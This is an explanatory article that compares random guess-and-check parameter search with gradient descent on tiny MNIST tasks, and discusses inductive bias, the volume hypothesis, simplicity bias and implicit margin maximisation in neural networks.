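# Random parameter search versus gradient descent on small MNIST tasks, and what the comparison shows about inductive bias

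## What is being compared, and why is it a puzzle that either method generalises?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for values that make the function fit a set of examples. The usual search method is gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps. Guess and check instead draws complete sets of parameters at random until one classifies every training example correctly. If networks found this way did as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, that would suggest that the ability to generalise comes mostly from the network's design. If they did worse, that would suggest that gradient descent also contributes to it. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison on very small image-recognition tasks, and later work has disputed what the experiment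 measured.

### The task and the network

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images, each 28 by 28 pixels, of digits handwritten by American census workers and high-school students. Normally 60,000 are used for training and 10,000 for testing. Good networks classify more than 99.5% of the test images correctly, so the full task is no longer hard. The comparison uses much smaller versions of it. In a typical set-up from *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024), the network trains on eight 0s and eight 7s and must then classify the 2,008 test images of those two digits. Its test accuracy is the share it gets right, and random guessing would get about 50%. A network generalises if it does well on these images, which it was not trained on.

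The tasks are this small because guessing would take too many tries on larger ones. A classifier that answered at random would get all 16 images right in a two-class task once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 right once in about 4.3 billion.

Most of these experiments use LeNet, a network that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs developed to read digits. It is a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches. Peleg and Hein's version has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels in the first layer and sixteen in the second. Three fully connected layers follow, with 120, 84 and 2 units, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. The two final units give one score per digit, and the digit with the higher score is the network's answer.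 The network has 43,746 parameters, or more than 2,700 for each of the 16 training images.

Gradient descent needs a finer measure of failure than a count of mistakes, because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no answer at all. It works on the training loss instead. Let m be the score of the right digit minus the score of the wrong one. The logistic loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.007 when the right digit leads by 5, and 5.007 when it trails by 5. The training loss is the average over the training images, and researchers call this loss, as a function of all the parameters, the loss landscape. At each step gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves a short way in the opposite direction:

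θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L the training loss and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using the loss on a small random batch of images. Both start from random parameters. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so even when a network classifies all 16 images correctly, more extreme scores can still lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the parameters after guess and check would have stopped.

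### Many fitting networks, good and bad

A network that classifies all 16 training images correctly meets 16 conditions with 43,746 parameters, so clearly more than one parameter setting can do it. Peleg and Hein use an earlier theorem to show that LeNet can fit any labels on up to 576 MNIST images. If 560 other images are added to the 16 training images, there are 2⁵⁶⁰ ways to label the additions, a number with 169 digits. For each labelling, some parameter setting produces exactly those labels and still gets the 16 training images right. One of these labellings is right on all 560 images, another is wrong on all 560, and the great majority are right on about half. In slides on their experiment, Chiang and colleagues similarly say that their LeNet can reach 100% training accuracy while misclassifying 10,000 test examples.

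It is also easy to deliberately make networks that fit the original training data but generalise poorly. One way is to add images with wrong labels to the training set and train until the network fits the whole set. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) call the results poisoned minima in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, where a minimum is a low point in the loss landscape.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this problem famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks without changing any settings. The figures below are for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation.

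| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer fully connected | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 16 MNIST images that is 2 × 16 + 784 = 816 parameters, and LeNet has over fifty times that many.

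This was a problem for classical learning theory, which bounds the gap between training error and error on new data by the network's capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If a network can fit random labels, its capacity is so high that the bound is too loose to be useful. Capacity also cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not, because both runs had the same capacity, architecture and optimiser, and differed only in their labels. Zhang and colleagues suspected that SGD favoured solutions that generalise, but they trained every network with SGD, so their experiment could not settle the question.

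Why networks that fit their training data also generalise is still an open question. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the bias of SGD as the prevailing explanation. The alternative it considers is the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of parameter space than those that generalise badly.

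### Inductive bias and its two possible sources

When several networks all fit the training images, the method's inductive bias determines which one it selects. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The term is not a criticism, because a method with no inductive bias would have no grounds for any prediction about a new image.

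Some inductive biases restrict which functions a method can produce. For example, a linear classifier cannot produce a curved decision boundary. Other biases are preferences among the functions a method can produce. LeNet can produce nearly any labelling of so few images, so its bias on these tasks must be mostly a preference. That preference can have two sources.

Architectural bias is the part of the inductive bias that is present when parameters are drawn at random from a stated distribution, before any training. The definition includes the distribution because the same architecture may favour different functions if its weights are distributed differently. Optimiser bias, which many papers call implicit bias, is what the training algorithm adds. Gradient descent starts from a random draw and uses the same architecture, so its networks can show both biases. Guess and check has effectively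 no optimiser, so its networks show only architectural bias.

Knowing where a bias comes from would not explain why it helps. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that current explanations tend to label the preferred networks "simple" and stop there. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good generalisation. The paper argues that no such theorem exists for the simplicity of one network within a very rich class, and that calling the network "simple" hides an assumption that the preference suits the task. A preference that works on handwritten digits, for example, is no use on random labels. The paper's objection applies to both kinds of bias.

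### Optimiser bias in a case simple enough to solve

For linear classifiers one can work out the optimiser's preference exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers by the sign of the sum. Suppose that some choice of weights gets every training example right, in which case the data are linearly separable. Many other choices will usually do so too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, turns towards one particular choice. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary keeps as far as possible from the nearest training examples. After t steps the weights are

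w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that satisfies y ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example x with label y = ±1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, so in the long run it has no effect on the direction of w, and the direction is all that matters for the answers.

This happens because of the shape of the loss. An example classified correctly with margin m contributes a gradient of size roughly e^(−m). As the weights grow, all the margins grow, and the gradients from the examples nearest the boundary become exponentially larger than the rest. Gradient descent then adds almost only multiples of those examples to the weights, and a weight vector built this way meets the conditions that define the maximum-margin solution.

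Two examples can show this: a positive one at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −1), with a boundary through the origin. Any weight vector (a, b) with both numbers positive separates them, so guess and check would accept any direction in that quarter of the plane. If gradient descent starts at (5, 1), it already separates the examples, but the boundary is only 0.20 from the negative one and 0.98 from the positive one. The algebra is easy if the loss is e^(−m), summed over the two examples, and the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous. The weights are then a = log(t + e⁵) and b = log(t + e). The distances are 0.64 and 0.77 by t = 100, and 0.70 and 0.71 by t = 1,000. Both approach 0.707, the largest distance any separator can keep from the nearer example.

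The loss includes neither the margin nor any penalty on large weights, so the preference must come from the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues stress that it is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step sizes, has a different bias on the same problem, and coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a different kind of margin. They also found that convergence is very slow: the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only like 1/log t. The margin can therefore keep improving long after every training example is classified correctly.

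It is less clear how far this carries over to networks like LeNet. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the extension to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections are homogeneous. If the loss gets low enough, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though that point need not be even a local optimum. As some evidence of the effect in practice, *Position* (2026) recounts that Lyu and Li saw margins grow steadily in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A large margin guarantees good generalisation for linear classifiers, but Vardi notes that it is unclear whether the known guarantees for deep networks are tight enough to cover training sets of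 realistic size. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect some optimiser bias in LeNet, but it doesn't establish how much that bias adds to test accuracy.

### Three meanings of "the same solutions"

The claim that random guessing and gradient descent find the same solutions can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The least demanding standard is equal average test accuracy. One uses each method to find many networks that fit the training data, then compares their average accuracy on the test set. Peleg and Hein use this as their main measure, partly because it does not depend on how one corrects the loss for the size of the weights. But it is coarse, because two networks with 90% accuracy on 2,008 test images each get about 200 wrong and may have no mistakes in common.

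A stronger claim is that gradient descent is as likely to find any given function as random search is, where a function means the list of answers a network gives on the test images. If that held, the average accuracies would also match, but two methods with the same average accuracy can still favour different functions. The stronger claim is also much harder to check, since 2,008 images in two classes allow 2²⁰⁰⁸ different lists.

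The claim may instead be that both methods end up in the same region of parameter space. This is a separate claim because many parameter vectors compute the same function, so two methods could find the same functions in regions far apart. In the two-example problem, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same answer on every input. In LeNet, one can reorder the 84 units of the last hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. That alone gives 84! arrangements, more than 10¹²⁶, scattered across parameter space.

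Studies of location in parameter space usually measure volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance that randomly drawn parameters land in a region around a trained network where behaviour stays much the same. Fan and colleagues measure how far one can move from a minimum in random directions before the training loss passes a threshold. Guess and check is more likely to hit a larger region, but the region's size does not determine test accuracy, because networks within one region of low training loss can differ in how well they generalise.

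## Why would randomly guessed parameters be expected to generalise?

Guess and check uses no test images and does not favour one fitting network over another. If its networks still do well on new images, then most of the volume of parameters that fit the training images must also give networks that classify new images well. The argument depends on measuring volume rather than counting functions.

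### From volumes to probabilities

Choose a distribution for the random parameters. Chiang and colleagues, for example, drew each one uniformly between −1 and 1. Let P(f) be the chance that a single draw computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] μ(θ) dθ

Here μ is the density of the chosen distribution, and the bracket equals 1 when the parameters θ compute f and 0 when they don't. For a uniform distribution, P(f) is the volume of f, the share of the parameter space whose networks compute f.

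Let P(S) be the chance that a random draw fits the training set S. This is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. Guess and check returns f on try k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k computes f, which has probability (1 − P(S))^(k−1) P(f). Adding this up over all k gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, derive the same formula from Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior probability of f. The training data rule out the functions that don't fit and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. Any preference among the functions that fit therefore comes from P(f), which depends on the architecture and parameter distribution but not on the training images.

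Suppose one good function fits the training set and has P(f) = 10⁻⁴, and a million bad functions also fit it, each with P(f) = 10⁻¹³. The bad functions' volumes add up to only 10⁶ × 10⁻¹³ = 10⁻⁷, so the good function has 1,000 times their combined volume. Guess and check would return the good function 99.9% of the time, after about 10,000 tries on average. Picking uniformly at random from a list of the fitting functions would return it about once in a million times.

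These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the result. With 10¹² bad functions of the same size, the bad volume would be 0.1, which is 1,000 times the volume of the good function. The combined volume of the bad functions therefore matters, however tiny each one is. *A brief note on simplicity bias* illustrates this using strings of zeros and ones. Few strings are nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, while exponentially many are an even mixture. Even if the probability of each string falls quickly as it becomes more mixed, a mixed string may still be the likely outcome. LeNet can label 560 extra images in 2⁵⁶⁰ ways, so the volumes of its bad functions have to be small enough to offset their number.

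A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all images fits n randomly chosen training images with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is wrong on half of all images, it has almost no chance of fitting 16. If it is wrong on only 10%, it has a 19% chance of fitting 16, but only about a 2 in 10¹⁴ chance of fitting 300. A function that is right on every image always fits. More training data therefore shifts the odds towards functions that generalise, provided that they occupy some volume of parameter space to begin with.

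This is the reasoning behind the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed. Guess and check is a direct test of it. Pakman and colleagues describe the hypothesis as also explaining the success of SGD, which would be more likely to land in the larger regions. That extension needs its own evidence, because SGD doesn't draw its final parameters at random, so the formula for P(f | S) may not apply to it.

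### Why simple functions take up more of parameter space

If every function had the same volume in parameter space, all labellings of the new images would be equally likely among the networks that fit the training data. Average test accuracy on two classes would then be 50%, no better than chance. The argument therefore needs a reason why functions that generalise well should have larger volumes.

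*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposes an explanation based on the parameter-function map, the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a hidden unit might have 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. If the outgoing weight is 0, the unit has no effect on the output, so all 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) settings of its incoming weights give the same function. If the outgoing weight is not 0, changing the incoming weights will often change the function. A function that needs only a few of the network's units leaves the remaining weights largely free, so it has many more settings than a function that needs every unit.

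Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, use this redundancy to prove that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise when a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Continuous weights are almost never exactly zero, but a unit with a very small outgoing weight will rarely change the network's answer.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how uneven the volumes are, using a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10 billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

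If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in 10 billion draws would have been less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact some functions came up again and again. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

P = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89 r)

which gives the most common function about 1% of all draws. If the same formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can't reveal probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. The curve hardly changed when the researchers switched between Gaussian and uniform parameters or varied their spread.

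The common functions were also simple ones. The main measure of complexity in the experiment comes from Lempel-Ziv compression. The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones. The compression method cuts such a string into words, each of them the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier, so a repetitive string needs few words. For a string x of length n the complexity is

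K(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

where N is the number of words. A string of all zeros or all ones has the value log₂(n), which is 7 for these functions. If one lists the inputs in counting order, a function that just copies its last input gives 010101…01. This splits into three words (0, then 1, then everything else), so its complexity is 21. A string with no pattern needs many more words.

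Every function with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure is flawed because it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and how easily changing the input flips the output.

They had expected a pattern of this kind from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs:

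P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each time the complexity rises by 1/a, the highest probability a function can have falls by half. In the original theory, K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No program can compute this length for every string, so the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity as a substitute. The theory also requires, among other conditions, that the map have a short description, be nonlinear, and have many more inputs than outputs.

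The formula only sets an upper limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it shows what form a bias would take but does not prove that a map is biased. The direct evidence for simplicity bias in the small network comes from the count of random draws.

Counting is impossible for realistic networks because the same function may never appear twice. The researchers instead estimated probabilities with a Gaussian process, a model that exactly describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They applied it to a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and simpler labellings were again more probable. When they replaced more and more of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images with random ones, their estimate of P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude. This offers an answer to the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised. A network can fit both true and random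 labels, but the parameter settings that fit the true ones take up far more volume.

Mingard and colleagues, also using Gaussian processes, estimated P(f | S) for individual functions that fit their training data. The estimates varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and functions with few test errors had much higher probabilities. Both results rely on the infinite-width approximation. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked this approximation against direct sampling on ten MNIST images and found close agreement, but ten images is a much easier test than 10,000.

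Simple functions are not always accurate. The small Boolean network generalised worse when Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on more complex target functions. The simplest functions, which give every image the same answer, are useless as classifiers. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, shows that random networks can tend towards these constant functions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, every layer has some chance of producing only zeros, and once one layer does, all later layers do too. If the width is fixed, the probability of a constant output therefore approaches 1 as depth increases. Berchenko argues that simplicity has a different cause in very wide networks, where each output is a smooth, well-behaved function of the input because it is the sum of many random contributions.

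A training set of eight 0s and eight 7s rules out the constant functions. The argument then works only if, among the functions that classify the 16 images correctly, those with the most volume in parameter space also separate 0s from 7s in general. Simplicity bias alone can't guarantee this. Pakman and colleagues regard the large volume of good functions as a consequence of simplicity bias, and object that treating volume as an explanation in its own right is close to circular.

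Not all networks have this bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines "chaotic" networks, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the extreme case, all functions become equally likely, and guess and check would do no better than chance on new images. The volume argument therefore depends on the architecture and the parameter distribution, although practitioners rarely use the settings that make networks chaotic.

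### What the number of guesses implies about error

Berchenko gives a version of the argument that does not require measuring all these volumes. Let p be the probability that a single guess computes the true function, which labels every image correctly. Such a guess fits the training set, so guess and check stops no later than the first one. The number of guesses until a true one appears follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The procedure therefore chooses from roughly 1/p guesses, however many functions the network could express.

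A short list leaves little room for a bad function to fit by luck. Take N functions, drawn before anyone sees the training set. A function with error above ε fits n random training images with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the N functions does so is at most N e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ, with N = 1/p, and solving for ε gives

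ε ≈ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The network that guess and check returns has an error below this value with probability about 1 − δ. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only through its effect on p.

The approximation treats the length of the list as fixed, although the search will sometimes take more than 1/p guesses. Buzaglo and colleagues account for this in their exact result, which replaces ln(1/δ) with 3 ln(2/δ). The table shows each version's upper bound on the error for p = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05.

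| Training images | Approximate bound on error | Bound from Buzaglo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.76 is worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin, and an error above 1 is impossible, so neither bound gives a useful guarantee at 16 images. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 images. At those sizes, the theorem is consistent with either good or poor test accuracy, so only the experiment can show which occurs.

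The value p = 10⁻⁴ may also be too high. Berchenko's proof concerns random trees of AND and OR gates, not neural networks. It uses the fact that a large random tree has a probability of at least 1 / (4 (8d)^L) of computing a given function of d binary inputs that needs L gates. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, this lower bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for a function that needs one gate and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for one that needs ten.

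The bound depends on the logarithm of p, so the number of images needed grows slowly as p shrinks. The approximate bound falls to 5% error with about 240 images if p = 10⁻⁴, and with about 1,800 if p = 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Both are many more than 16 images. Berchenko estimates that a million training examples of 784 pixels each would be enough to do better than chance on functions with several hundred thousand gates.

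Another limitation is that p counts only guesses that are right on every image. A network with 99% accuracy would be good enough for most purposes but contributes nothing to p. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound that depends instead on P(S), the chance of fitting the training set. This is at least as large as p, and guess and check provides an estimate of it: the number of successes divided by the number of guesses. With probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the average error ε of the fitting networks satisfies

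−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

If P(S) = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, the limit on error is still 65% at 16 images. It becomes informative with much more data. For 10,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated a limit of 13.4% for a convolutional network. Their SGD-trained networks had an actual error of 2.3%. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 48.5% and the actual error 32.0%. The comparison assumes that SGD finds fitting functions roughly in proportion to their volume, so it can't also prove that SGD does so.

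### Why the test has to be so small

Guess and check takes 1/P(S) tries on average, where P(S) is the probability that a random guess fits the training set S. If each guess labelled the images at random, fitting n images in c classes would take cⁿ tries. This is manageable for 32 images in two classes, but 30 images in ten classes would take 10³⁰ tries, or about 30 trillion years at a billion guesses per second.

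Peleg and Hein note that random networks tend to give every image the same answer, which can make them worse than coin flips at fitting a small training set that contains both digits. On larger sets, random networks can do far better than coin flips. Peleg and Hein fitted 128 images of 0s and 7s by guessing networks, although coin flips would have needed about 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries.

Random guessing can work because the number of tries it takes depends on how well the guessed networks generalise. Suppose a training set of n images gains one more. The chance of fitting all n + 1, divided by the chance of fitting the first n, is the chance that a random network that fits the first n also gets the new image right. On average, this equals the test accuracy of guess and check. At 50% accuracy each new image doubles the number of tries, but at 90% it adds only 11%. If accuracy were 90% from the start,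 fitting 128 images would take about 720,000 tries. Fitting 128 images by guessing is therefore evidence of a helpful architectural bias, even before measuring test accuracy.

The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of training images, and it grows faster on harder tasks. If networks that fit the training images in a ten-class task got a third of new images right, each added training image would triple the number of tries. Thirty images would then take about 2 × 10¹⁴ tries, and 300 would be infeasible.

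A bigger network does not necessarily make guessing harder. When Peleg and Hein widened LeNet from 269 parameters to 43,746, the chance of fitting the MNIST training images stayed about the same. Valle Pérez and colleagues had made a similar prediction, that adding parameters should not change P(f) much once a network can express all the functions in question. Researchers can therefore run guess and check on networks with thousands of times more parameters than training images, as long as there are few images and only two classes.

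## What did the original guess-and-check experiment do and find?

Chiang and colleagues began with a puzzle, which they describe in slides for a talk on the work. A larger network has more parameter settings that fit the training data but fail on new data, yet larger networks usually do better in practice. The common explanation is that gradient descent avoids these bad settings, which guess and check has no way of doing.

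### How the comparison worked

The main experiment used versions of LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters. Each task had two classes, from either MNIST or CIFAR-10, and between 2 and 32 training images. Guess and check drew each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1.

SGD started from parameters drawn from the same range, which Peleg and Hein later argued put it at a disadvantage. The experiment then compared the test accuracies of two groups of networks, all with 100% training accuracy.

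The experiment needed many fitting networks to estimate a method's average. The code that Chiang and colleagues released trains large numbers of models in parallel on different machines and saves the results in one shared database. Guess and check is easy to run this way because the guesses are independent. A hundred machines will find fitting networks about a hundred times as fast as one.

### Why the loss has to be normalised

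Raw training loss is useless for comparing networks that all have perfect training accuracy, because scaling up the last layer of any such network can make its loss as low as one likes without changing its answers. For example, if a network gives the right digit a lead of 0.1 over the wrong one on every training image, its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.64. Multiplying every parameter in the last layer by 100 also multiplies both scores by 100, so the lead becomes 10 and the loss falls to about 0.00005. The network still gives the same answer on every image, whether or not the image is in the training set.

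Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by normalising the weights of each layer before calculating the loss, for both guess and check and SGD. Peleg and Hein write the normalisation as a division. In terms of the lead, it is

γ(x) = (score of the right class − score of the wrong class) / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖)

where ‖W₁‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the first layer, and so on up to the last layer, L. The normalised loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−γ)) over the training images. Multiplying the last layer by 100 now multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, so the normalised loss stays the same.

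A tie between the classes gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. A network that fits the training data scores the correct class higher on every training image, so its normalised loss is below that. When γ is small, log(1 + e^(−γ)) is close to 0.693 − γ/2, so the normalised loss measures the correct class's average lead relative to the size of the weights. A low value means the network separates the two classes by a wide margin for weights of that size.

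The correction makes little difference when comparing guesses with each other. The product of the layer norms in a LeNet of 43,746 parameters varies by only about 5% from guess to guess when the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The correction matters more when comparing guesses with networks trained by SGD, because training can change the size of the weights.

### A match within loss bins

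Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks that fit the training data into bins by normalised loss and compared the two methods within each bin. They report that guess and check performed very similarly to SGD on two-class MNIST and also on two-class CIFAR-10, where the classes are much harder to tell apart.

On MNIST, the guessed networks also did much better on new images than linear models did. With 784 pixels and at most 32 training images, a linear classifier can normally fit the training set too, so LeNets with random weights must have some useful bias that linear classifiers lack. The comparison also helps to rule out the explanation that two digits are so different that any model fitting a few examples will separate them.

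The reported match between guess and check and SGD holds only for networks in the same loss bin. According to the slides, without separate bins "SGD would perform much much better", because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses.

A method's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies in the bins:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of networks in bin b) × (average accuracy in bin b)

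Two methods can have the same accuracy in every bin of this sum but different overall averages, because their networks are distributed differently across the bins. In an invented case with two bins, networks from either method average 80% accuracy at high loss and 95% at low loss. If 95% of the guessed networks have high loss, guess and check averages 80.75%. If 90% of the SGD networks have low loss, SGD averages 93.5%, almost 13 percentage points more.

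The size of the overall gap seems to depend on how one runs SGD. When Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of 0s and 7s and the same starting range, they found almost no gap even without bins, with 82.8% for guess and check and 83.6% for SGD.

It is reasonable to compare networks at equal loss, because many different networks share any given loss and some are better than others. If SGD tended to find the better ones, its networks should beat the guessed networks in the same loss bin, but Chiang and colleagues saw no clear sign of that. Guess and check can also include a loss requirement. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* describes it as drawing parameters until the training loss falls below some threshold, which is a stricter test than getting every training image right. This version still selects networks purely by volume, but from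 a smaller region of parameter space, so it takes longer. If one guess in 10,000 fits the training images, and one fitting guess in 1,000 has a low enough loss, the search needs 10 million guesses on average.

But reaching a low normalised loss may itself be part of the optimiser's bias. The two-example problem from the first section shows how much of that bias the loss bins can hide. Every weight vector (a, b) with both numbers positive separates the examples, and gradient descent turns towards the direction in which a and b are equal. With the weights scaled to length 1, the logistic loss is 0.459 at the starting point (5, 1) and 0.401, the lowest possible, at the maximum-margin direction. Any loss between these values belongs to only two directions, which mirror each other as (5, 1) and (1, 5) do.

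Suppose we run both methods many times on this problem, starting gradient descent from random points. Within any narrow loss bin, about half of the separators from each method will point in one of the two directions and half in the other, so the methods will match in every bin, whatever test set we use. Yet gradient descent has a strong bias here, which a theorem describes exactly. The comparison misses this bias because it acts by lowering the normalised loss, which each bin holds fixed.

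By contrast, LeNet networks with the same normalised loss can give very different answers, so a match between SGD and guess and check within loss bins is informative. It suggests that, under the experiment's conditions, SGD added little beyond its effect on the loss. That effect is still optimiser bias, because guess and check accepts any network that fits the training data, whether its loss is high or low.

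### Lower losses and wider networks

Chiang and colleagues found that, among guessed networks with 100% training accuracy, those with lower normalised loss did better on the test images. SGD played no part in producing these networks, so it cannot have caused this relation, which must already exist among random parameters.

This finding complicates the volume argument because most fitting guesses have higher losses, while those that generalise best tend to have lower ones. Volume can explain why an ordinary fitting guess does better than chance, but an optimiser that reliably reaches the rarer low-loss region would still have an advantage. Chiang and colleagues say it is an open question why lower-loss networks generalise better. One possible reason is that a network that scores the correct label well above any other on its training images can tolerate larger differences between those images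 and new ones.

The other secondary finding was that wider LeNets, which have more filters or units in each layer, had better test accuracy when found by guessing. Peleg and Hein explain that this comparison was also made within bins of normalised loss. Chiang and colleagues concluded from it that widening a network increases the volume of its good minima. If they are right, this would largely solve the puzzle about size. Wider networks would have more bad solutions, but the volume of their good solutions would grow even more, so no optimiser would be needed to select the good ones. Peleg and Hein dispute the conclusion, arguing that this normalised loss is not comparable between networks of different widths.

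### Searches that improve a network step by step

Guess and check cannot handle many images or many classes, so Chiang and colleagues used two other methods for larger tasks. Both are zeroth-order methods, meaning they use the value of the loss but never its gradient. Unlike guess and check, they start from one network and gradually improve it.

Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time. In its standard form, it tries moving the parameter up or down by a fixed amount and keeps the change if the loss falls. When no such move lowers the loss, it shrinks the step and continues. This is slow for a network, because trying both directions for each of 43,746 parameters takes 87,492 loss evaluations. One gradient calculation gives the slope for every parameter and takes only as much computation as a few loss evaluations.

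Random Greedy Search changes all the parameters at once. It picks a random point near the best network found so far and moves there if the new network is better. Otherwise it tries another point.

With these methods, the researchers could use more training images and more than two classes. They also tried few-shot tasks, in which a network has to learn each class from a handful of images. In the abstract, Chiang and colleagues describe their gradient-free methods' test accuracy as comparable to SGD's in both low-sample and few-shot settings.

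Pattern Search and Random Greedy can manage larger training sets because they can make use of partial progress. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens for only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings. Guessing whole settings at random takes about a million tries. If the lock also shows how many switches are correct, one can open it after trying at most 20 flips, by flipping the switches one by one and keeping each flip that raises the count. The two searches use the training loss in a similar way, although a network's parameters, unlike the switches, interact.

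The same help makes these experiments unsuitable as tests of the volume hypothesis. Guess and check finds a region of fitting networks with probability proportional to the region's volume, whereas a step-by-step search's chance of finding it depends on how many starting points have a downhill path leading there. Suppose one region takes up 1% of parameter space and another 0.01%. Guess and check will land in the larger region 100 times as often, but if the downhill paths from most starting points lead to the smaller region, a step-by-step search will usually end up there. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues concede that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, and say they included them to test at least some larger training sets.

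Nor are the two methods as far from gradient descent as the lack of gradients suggests. Suppose Random Greedy proposes small steps by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter. If the steps are so small that the loss is nearly linear around the current point, it accepts the half of them that go downhill, and the average accepted step is

−σ √(2/π) ∇L / ‖∇L‖

This points in exactly the direction gradient descent would take. Pattern Search also moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, as long as its steps are small. It is close to coordinate descent, which Soudry and colleagues noted has its own implicit bias on linear problems.

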